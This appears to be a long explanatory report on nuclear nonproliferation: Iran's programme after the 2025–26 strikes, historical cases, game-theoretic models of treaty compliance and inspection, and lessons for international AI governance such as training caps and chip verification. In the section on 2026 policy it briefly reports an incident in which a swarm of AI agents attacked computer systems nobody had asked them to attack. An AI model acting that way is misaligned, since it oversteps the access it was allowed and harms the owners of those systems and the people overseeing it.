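The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials have said that enrichment stopped because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western powers believe most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived. Diplomats think much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. In early 2026, the agency used satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic near a tunnel entrance, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried.

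On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September they agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Later that month Britain, France and Germany restored six UN resolutions that require Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran said the Cairo agreement was void, and formally ended it on 20 November after the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned that without inspectors each government would rely on its own intelligence, and negotiators would have no agreed facts to start from.

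Iran did allow some inspections at undamaged sites, and in February 2026 it held indirect talks with the United States in Geneva. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended to advise on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Inspections stopped again. In June Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Trump wanted Iran to give up its enriched uranium, but that negotiators were working on a preliminary deal that left nuclear issues for later. That month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed in July.

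On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was reportedly 23 to three, with eight abstentions. In a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said they had delayed this step for more than a year to give Iran a chance to cooperate.

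Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that the American and Israeli attacks caused the alleged non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the board's original finding, which came the day before the first attack and concerned older questions. They more plausibly explain why inspectors lost access afterwards. The agency holds that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but also that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement.

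By late November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. According to a confidential IAEA report seen by Reuters, the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency has also lacked access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. A hidden plant with 175 centrifuges, each doing five separative work units a year, could enrich enough of the 60 percent uranium for one weapon in five or six weeks.

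Iran remains a party to the NPT. In September members of parliament submitted a bill to leave it, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who heads a parliamentary committee, said that several such bills were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leadership, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. Leaving would end Iran's duty under the treaty to accept inspections, but the threat to leave also gives Iran bargaining power.

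The attacks reduced Iran's ability to produce more enriched uranium and other governments' knowledge of the uranium it already has. The 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor had a similarly mixed effect, but Iraq then had neither a working enrichment industry nor a stockpile like Iran's. Iran is not known to have built a weapon in the 18 months since the first strikes. The reason could be the damage, fear of another attack, or a decision by its leaders, and outsiders cannot tell which without inspections.

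### What the cases have in common

Threats alone do not explain which states built the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan faced dangers comparable to those facing Israel and Pakistan. All four relied on the United States, but Washington used its influence over them very differently.

| Country | Main supporter | What the supporter did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | United States | protected it and opposed a German bomb | never built one |
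| South Korea | United States | threatened loans and the alliance | cancelled reprocessing plant in 1976 |
| Taiwan | United States | demanded closure of its reactor | stopped in 1988 |
| Israel | United States | stopped pressing it to join the NPT in 1969 | probably had weapons by 1967 |
| Pakistan | United States and China | the United States resumed aid in 1981; China helped with weapon design | tested in 1998 |
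| North Korea | China | kept up trade and aid | tested in 2006 |

Pressure from a supporting state worked when it came early and the supporter was willing to risk the relationship. Pakistan's supporter cared more about a war than about stopping the bomb, and North Korea's cared more about its neighbour's stability. Robichaud describes a bargain within the Cold War alliances in which countries received protection on condition that they did without nuclear weapons. That bargain is weaker when the supporter needs its ally as much as the ally needs protection.

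Prestige is harder to trace because officials usually justify a bomb by pointing to an enemy, whatever their other motives, but it helps explain why India's governing party wanted to test openly. New leaders often made the final decision. Brandt, Lee and de Klerk each ended or gave up a nuclear option soon after taking office, and India tested two months after a change of government. A new leader can abandon an old policy without admitting a mistake. New leaders also tend to come to power when a country's circumstances are changing, so their personal influence is easy to overstate.

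These cases cannot show how often any method works. Historians usually choose famous programmes, so the sample leaves out governments that never began one, as does the record of sanctions. The evidence is also uneven, because inspectors examined South Africa's records and Iraq's factories, while Israel still keeps its programme secret. Politicians who end a programme, or persuade another state to end one, also have reasons to claim credit.

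There are also too few cases to separate the causes. A strong supporter, a serious threat, a desire for prestige and a new leader can each be present or absent, which gives 16 possible combinations. This history has only 13 countries, including Iraq, Syria and Iran, and several of them share a combination. A case can show that a cause was present and that officials acted on it, but not that the result would have been different without it.

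### Pressure for new weapons programmes

American protection restrained several allies in the past, so doubts about it have revived interest in nuclear weapons. Polls regularly find that about 70 percent of South Koreans want their country to have its own. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in January 2023. That April, the United States promised him closer consultation on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

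Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected a South Korean bomb. But in November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process that could lead to civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. The arrangement may reassure South Korea, but it could also increase the country's nuclear latency, which American officials worked to limit in the 1970s. South Korea still depends on imported reactor fuel and foreign trade, so openly pursuing a bomb would be very costly.

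The European debate is mostly about sharing French and British nuclear protection. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss a wider European role for France's nuclear forces, and Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, wanted talks with France and Britain. That July France and Britain agreed that they could coordinate the use of their nuclear forces. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, went further, telling parliament that Poland should look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons. Germany would have to break both the NPT and the 1990 treaty on its reunification to build a bomb.

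Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and in 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, which strengthened doubts about such promises. Ukraine had never controlled the missiles' launch codes, so keeping the warheads would not have given it a ready deterrent. Other governments may still see its experience as a warning against trading weapons for assurances.

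Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, and Pakistani officials gave conflicting accounts of whether it included nuclear protection. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had finished negotiating on civil nuclear cooperation. The main obstacle in those talks had long been whether Saudi Arabia would be allowed to enrich uranium. The country has no known enrichment plant, so building its own weapon would probably take many years without another state's help.

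## Models of when states keep to a ban

Political scientists cannot easily separate the causes of restraint in case histories, because governments face several pressures at once. They therefore also use mathematical models, in which they can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. For example, they can ask when a government would keep to a ban even if it could gain by secretly breaking it.

### The basic game

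Suppose two rival states each decide whether to test nuclear weapons. The numbers show how well the first state does, and higher is better.

| First state | Rival refrains | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refrains | 3 | 1 |
| Tests | 4 | 2 |

Each state gains a point by testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore test and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

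Monitoring can change the outcome, because a state gets the 4 only while its rival doesn't know about the tests. Let *p* be the chance that others catch a cheating state, *L* what the state then loses compared with complying, and *G* what it gains if nobody notices. Cheating brings an average of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, so a state that cares only about the average complies if

*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*.

If a state would lose as much by being caught cheating as it would gain by cheating undetected, the chance of catching it must be at least 50 percent to deter it. If the loss would be nine times the gain, a 10 percent chance is enough.

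A state that has already tested hundreds of devices usually gains less from a secret test, so weaker monitoring can deter it. Very small tests are also less useful to the tester, but they are easier to hide.

The loss depends on what other governments do after they catch a cheat. Kaplow points out that most security agreements have no formal means of punishment and leave individual states to decide whether to punish. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. Suppose others would catch a cheat 40 percent of the time but punish only half of those they catch, and an unpunished cheat keeps its gain. The chance of punishment is then 20 percent, and the loss must be four times the gain to deter cheating, compared with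 one and a half times if every cheat caught were punished.

Harsh punishment can also make it harder for a state to back down. In *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Watson Institute, 2021), the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that states caught seeking weapons return to compliance more readily if they can deny that they ever broke the rules, which dual-use technology makes possible. But a state that expects to escape embarrassment has less to lose by cheating.

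### Inspection quotas and the chance of catching a test

A hypothetical example shows how the compliance condition depends on whether there are seven inspections a year or only two or three, the two sides' figures in early 1963. Suppose there are 70 ambiguous tremors a year, including any hidden tests. As in the earlier calculation, inspectors choose at random which tremors to investigate and always recognise a test site.

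| Hidden tests | Inspections | Chance of catching at least one | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 4% | 22 |
| 5 | 7 | 42% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 20% | 4 |

A series of tests is much easier to catch than one test, but it is also worth more to the state. If five tests are worth five times as much as one, then to be deterred by seven inspections, the state must stand to lose about seven times the value of a single test. To be deterred from one test, it must stand to lose nine times that value, so the required loss is fairly similar in the two cases.

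Intelligence can matter more than the number of inspections allowed. Suppose spies and satellites narrow the 70 tremors to 14 suspicious ones, with an 80 percent chance that a single hidden test is among them. Seven inspections of that shortlist would then find the test 40 percent of the time, and three would find it 17 percent of the time. Seven inspections chosen at random from all 70 tremors would find it only 10 percent of the time. Better seismology also helps, because it shortens the list of ambiguous tremors. Neither helps if a state muffles its test so well that the tremor never appears on the list.

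### When inspection makes a state less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why a state that intends to comply with a ban might refuse inspections, even though they would make its promise believable.

In their model, two states could both save the cost of weapons by agreeing on the outcome that an arms race would produce. A state can show that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it, so fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why states seldom agree. But inspectors may also see things that would help their own government in a war, such as weak defences or the locations of targets.

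In each round of the model, one state can spend *k* on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. A successful attempt becomes obvious to everyone. Let *B* be how much better off the arming state is with the new weapons than under punishment, and *S* the most it could lose if the deal collapsed. Leaving aside a small discount for future rounds, the state complies if

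[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*B* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that the attempt becomes known, multiplied by what the state then loses. The right side is the expected benefit of the attempt minus its cost. Suppose *S* is 20, *B* is 50 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, monitoring must detect at least 11 percent of failed attempts. If the chance is 30 percent, it must detect at least 57 percent. A state with advanced nuclear technology therefore has to accept closer monitoring.

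Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Under their second condition, the security requirement, inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If reassurance requires 57 percent detection but anything above 40 percent would make an attack attractive, no deal is possible. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

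The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is one of their examples. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Iraq is the opposite case. The office that had hidden its weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had reportedly placed agents among the inspectors. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that officials discussed this danger. Many American leaders wrongly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had banned weapons.

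### The test ban and the NPT as tests of the theory

The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) fits the theory well, because it covered only explosions that each side could detect without entering the other's territory. It left out underground tests, because verifying a ban on them seemed to require inspectors. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite a top secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963. According to that paper, the Soviets mainly worried that inspectors would find targets for an American strike. Soviet leaders also objected to any authority on their territory that they did not control, a second worry that the model leaves out.

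Other parts of the test-ban record fit the model less well. Seven inspections would probably have exposed few more Soviet secrets than three, so military secrecy hardly explains why the two sides could not agree on a number. The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 also covered underground tests, without any inspections. In 1986 the United States kept testing even though Mikhail Gorbachev had let American seismographs into the Soviet Union.

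The model assumes that both states prefer shared restraint if they can trust it, and that last case shows why this assumption matters. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible, through a deal. But a deal to stop testing could not have given the Reagan administration the tested designs it wanted.

The design of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's (NPT) safeguards supports the theory. Inspectors mainly check material at civil plants, which are large, few in number and hold few military secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that preventing states from turning the material into bombs would require access to many military bases, where that work could pass for ordinary explosives testing. They explain the 2015 Iran agreement in the same way, since it provided close monitoring of nuclear plants but not of military bases. Commercial concerns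 were also an obstacle, and were the main reason West Germany and Japan limited inspections.

The theory also suggests that Iran may have kept inspectors away from its bombed sites since 2025 because their findings could help the next attack. Iran would also keep them away if it were hiding uranium, so the refusal alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

Critics question how much the trade-off explains about arms control. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that the details of monitoring can matter only once rivals are willing to negotiate. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that governments also use agreements to gain an advantage, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

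The trade-off is also hard to measure separately from the outcome it is meant to explain. In the missile talks, Soviet political leaders came to think that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence. Gorbachev's wish for an agreement may have changed how dangerous inspections seemed, rather than the perceived danger determining whether he wanted an agreement. Public positions can also mislead. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

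### The superpowers and the NPT

A ban also needs someone to punish violations. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly enforced the NPT. They call this collusion because the two governments agreed in private and at other states' expense.

Coe and Vaynman combine two older explanations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In one, the superpowers formed a cartel and forced other states to do without nuclear weapons. In the other, those states agreed to do without them in a "grand bargain" for civil technology and promises of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman think that most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and joined willingly, but that a few wanted the bomb and would stop only under pressure. The superpowers could sustain that pressure only if there were few such states. They also had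 to cooperate, because otherwise either could leave the other to apply the pressure alone or take advantage of the other's restraint.

Suppose stopping each determined state costs 10 units, and each superpower values limiting the spread of weapons at 40. Stopping five states costs 50, which is too much for one superpower but worthwhile if the two pay 25 each. With 20 determined states, each superpower's share would be 100 and neither would pay. Coercion is therefore affordable only when enough states join willingly that few have to be stopped, and it reassures the willing members that their neighbours will not get the bomb.

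Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on a set of cases in which states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They found that the superpowers reacted largely as predicted, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation. For example, both superpowers pressured South Africa before it cancelled a test in 1977. But they did not stop Israel, India or Pakistan. The United States alone pressured Taiwan and South Korea. The Soviet Union at most refrained from helping those two programs, which is hard to distinguish from having no interest in helping them.

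The theory is weaker on how the cooperation began. Coe and Vaynman say that until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in some of its allies having nuclear weapons, and that trouble with France and China changed their minds. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), replies that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany. He thinks the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other, so both wanted a stable Europe. In the same forum, Elisabeth Roehrlich asks how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, such as the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the PTBT. During the test-ban talks, the United States did try to collude with Nikita Khrushchev over China's nuclear programme, but the attempt failed.

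Nuti also cites Balazs Szalontai's research on the Soviet response to India. The Soviet Union resented India's criticism of the NPT in the late 1960s because it might encourage West Germany to resist the treaty. By the time India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed the treaty and a nuclear India could help balance China, so the Soviet Union did not criticise the test. Other states get little reassurance from a superpower that enforces the rules only when it has no more urgent interest.

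Other historians doubt the grand bargain. Eliza Gheorghe discusses research by Dane Swango in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), *Forum, No. 8*. Swango found that the treaty's promise of civil technology was a small concession for the United States because it largely continued existing American policy. This makes the promise a less likely reason for American restraint, though other governments may still have gained from it.

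The end of the Cold War tested whether enforcing non-proliferation required two cooperating superpowers. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland found in *A subtle call to greatness* that American non-proliferation policy became stronger after the Soviet Union collapsed. Governments that resisted American pressure could no longer turn to a rival superpower. Two superpowers can share the burden of enforcement, but they may protect violators if they compete. A single dominant power has to carry more of the burden itself, but no rival superpower can protect violators from it.

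The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the cooperation behind the regime. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes a debate among American experts over whether to accept nuclear weapons in allied states. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the main danger of accepting them is that states which held back willingly would stop expecting their neighbours to do the same.

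### What the models assume

Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, fear of cheating cannot by itself prevent an agreement between states. Whether real governments resemble the states in the model is a historical question. All these models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but American presidents had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two thirds of the Senate. Coe and Vaynman argue that perfect monitoring would satisfy the sceptics at home, but it would not satisfy officials who wanted to go on testing.

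The basic condition also assumes that nobody accuses an innocent state. If a complying state has a chance *f* of receiving the same punishment by mistake, the condition becomes

(*p* − *f*)*L* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*.

If a cheating state has a 42 percent chance of being caught, the loss needed to deter it is 1.4 times the gain from cheating. Adding a 10 percent chance of a false accusation raises that to 1.8 times. The American charges in 1984 that Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons show that false accusations can happen.

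A state caught cheating may still go unpunished, because the government that detected the violation may keep its evidence secret. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on how publishing evidence of cheating can make the next violation harder to detect or encourage other states to break the rules.

The hardest quantity to measure is how much a government would lose by cheating compared with what it would gain. In the inspection example, if the loss were ten times the gain from a single test, a quota of seven inspections would deter the test but a quota of three would not. At five times the gain, neither quota would work, and at 25 times, both would. Nobody in 1963 knew the real ratio, so even agreement about the seismology would not have settled how many inspections were enough.

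## Applying the nuclear record to AI

People who want limits on AI face the question of how much uncertainty about cheating a government should accept, which American and Soviet negotiators failed to settle in 1963. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends that anyone designing such limits study the negotiators' dispute over inspections. Others want to copy nuclear institutions. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a guide. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a similar agency for AI, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a regulator like the one that oversees American nuclear plants. People who want faster AI development also draw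 on nuclear history, including those who call for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Some study the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control nuclear technology. Others borrow ideas about arms races and deterrence, or treat the IAEA and the arms treaties as models for new institutions. More recent works look at the regulation of nuclear power stations. One proposal from these works would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit.

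Hatz argues that much of the research on nuclear precedents for AI doesn't depend on a close likeness between the two technologies, in reply to the common objection that they differ too much for the precedents to help. Nuclear strategy gives researchers concepts for describing a dangerous rivalry, even where the rivalry works differently. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings, and the bold proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold ones now. On this view, it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

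This is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but a weaker reason to rely on it. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made a recommendation, so the sample favours researchers who found the comparison helpful. A warning can be valuable even when two technologies have little in common, but the claim that governments can repeat nuclear restraint holds only if AI has a counterpart to whatever made that restraint possible.

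### The lesson of the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a revised version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. An international authority would control uranium mines and own or manage all dangerous nuclear plants. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and would not give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

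The historian Waqar Zaidi and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe studied this episode in 2021. According to Hatz's summary, they found that a shocking new technology can briefly make radical ideas respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously discussed giving up a national monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon. Support faded because of the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, political manoeuvring in Washington and too much secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberations as well as other countries' trust. They also warned against drawing firm conclusions from one case.

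In another study in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States would have kept its scientists' knowledge of how to build a bomb even after giving up its bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

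### Proposals that borrow from the nuclear regimes

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers called weights until the model performs well. Engineers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Running the finished model is called inference.

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at all mental tasks until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require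 approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open models released in 2025, each took four to five times the 10²⁴ limit to train.

To enforce the cap, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers to locate existing chips, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuing access to these sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips.

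Several parts of this plan have nuclear counterparts. The cap resembles the 150-kiloton limit on weapons tests, the inspections resemble IAEA safeguards, and the treaty would also put export controls on chips and the machines that make them. A council led by the United States and China would run it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union led enforcement of the NPT. But the treaty is meant to end the development of better AI, and the nuclear treaties achieved least in stopping weapons from improving. A ban on test explosions could count as a success even as missiles became more accurate, whereas Scher and colleagues' treaty would fail if models kept improving by some other route.

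Other proposals focus on who gets the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, would control advanced chips as governments control fissile material, guard model weights against theft, and build in safeguards against misuse. They add a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power would refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because it would know that a rival could sabotage its data centres.

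The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, but Cold War deterrence relied on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas the threat here is to strike a project before it succeeds. The Israeli attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is therefore a closer precedent. Iraq responded by moving its nuclear work into secret facilities, and a state that feared strikes on its data centres could do the same with its AI work.

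O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), another plan in Hatz's review, is named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict chip supplies to states that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of actors have advanced AI under agreed norms of use and arrangements for sharing the benefits. It would need less intrusive monitoring than a general cap.

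Both plans depend on a group of advanced states, so they invite India's complaint about the NPT, that the rules favour those who already have the technology. Sharing benefits is meant to answer this complaint. In the nuclear case, sharing may also have aided weapons programmes, since some studies link them to civil nuclear aid. Providing access to an AI service may give away less than supplying a reactor, because a customer can use a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

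Many writers suggest an "IAEA for AI", but Hatz found that most studies of the idea also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, and software is harder to track than uranium. Many researchers therefore prefer to combine parts of several institutions, including those for aviation and climate science.

### Where policy stands in late 2026

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. More than 1,300 people signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington research institute. The letter did not specify how pacing would work. Fortune reported that some experts favoured a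 deal like those in nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and verification.

That September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. His plan would first place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The last step would be to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

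Amodei says pacing does not mean "halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei heads a leading AI company, so he has a commercial interest in slowing down alongside competitors rather than alone, and the September essay says coordination would protect companies from losing ground.

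The nuclear record contains no real precedent for limiting the speed of development, because the test treaties limited explosions, not the pace of research. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, as the precedent for his evaluators.

In his essays, Amodei also says the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two would let researchers learn a great deal. But governments can also use a pause for other purposes. The Soviet Union probably used the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 to prepare for new tests.

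On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that people must always keep control of AI systems, and warned of a "dangerous tipping point" if AI began to improve itself without them. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain will seek as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check their work. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. These principles for safe development do not include a cap on training.

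Britain intends to seek an international agreement on AI regulation before passing an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), the nuclear specialists LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent, and should come before international frameworks. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban did not have this domestic problem, because their governments already owned or directed the nuclear testing they wanted to limit.

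The nuclear regime that governments might use as a model is also in poor condition. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone can rebuild the treaties of the superpower era now that there are three leading nuclear powers. It describes better prospects for agreements on the use of AI in nuclear matters, where concern about AI has already led to modest cooperation.

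### Seeing a training run from a distance

The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) can detect underground explosions because they shake the ground in other countries. A large training run has no such effect, but it needs thousands of chips in one or more large buildings with a heavy supply of electricity, and satellites can help to find these buildings. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or analyse military intelligence, and outsiders would need records or inspections to tell how they are being used.

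*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda with James McKeon (2026), argues that people who work on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that countries don't use their civil nuclear industry to make weapons. Under arms control treaties, governments judge whether their rivals are keeping a particular promise, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. A cap on AI training would need some of both, because private companies own most of the data centres and rival governments would want to check each other.

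Daley gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that no one has exceeded the limit, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The same information would also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off for weapons inspections, and it is worse where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise from above, with a fermenter that might be making beer, vaccines or germ weapons.

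New methods could reduce the problem. Chips might produce a cryptographic proof that they stayed within the limit without revealing what they computed. Daley would require any such system to let the inspected country check exactly what information left the building, but calls it "conjecture" whether this would work against a hostile state. Better AI could also make the problem worse, since a rival could store harmless-looking data and use more capable systems to extract secrets from it years later. A government that fears this will share less, and its opponents will then demand more access because they are less certain that it is complying.

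Baker is more optimistic, arguing that preparation could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification. For each type of nuclear verification, the strongest system has had no known major failure. Governments might hesitate to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all disclosed their civil nuclear sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union also disclosed their nuclear weapon bases. Rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards, or lower. Baker also points out that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA, for example, inspected research reactors before it inspected whole nuclear industries.

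The two positions are closer than they look, because Baker's conclusion depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. The comparison with weapon bases is imperfect, because an inspector at a missile base cannot carry off a missile, while someone with enough access to a data centre might copy the model.

Timing matters more for AI than for nuclear testing. Governments still have time to respond if a nuclear test is detected after it happens, since one test does not create an arsenal. But if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after it ends, the developer already has the model and may have copied it elsewhere. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides have agreed on in advance.

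### Chips compared with fissile material

AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input that governments can control as they control fissile material. Advanced chips come close, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Slightly weaker models may also be good enough for most purposes, so a state could often do without the best chips.

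Klyman and Piliero, also critics of the nuclear analogy, accept that chips resemble fissile material. They note that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can control hardware far more easily than data or algorithms. They concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

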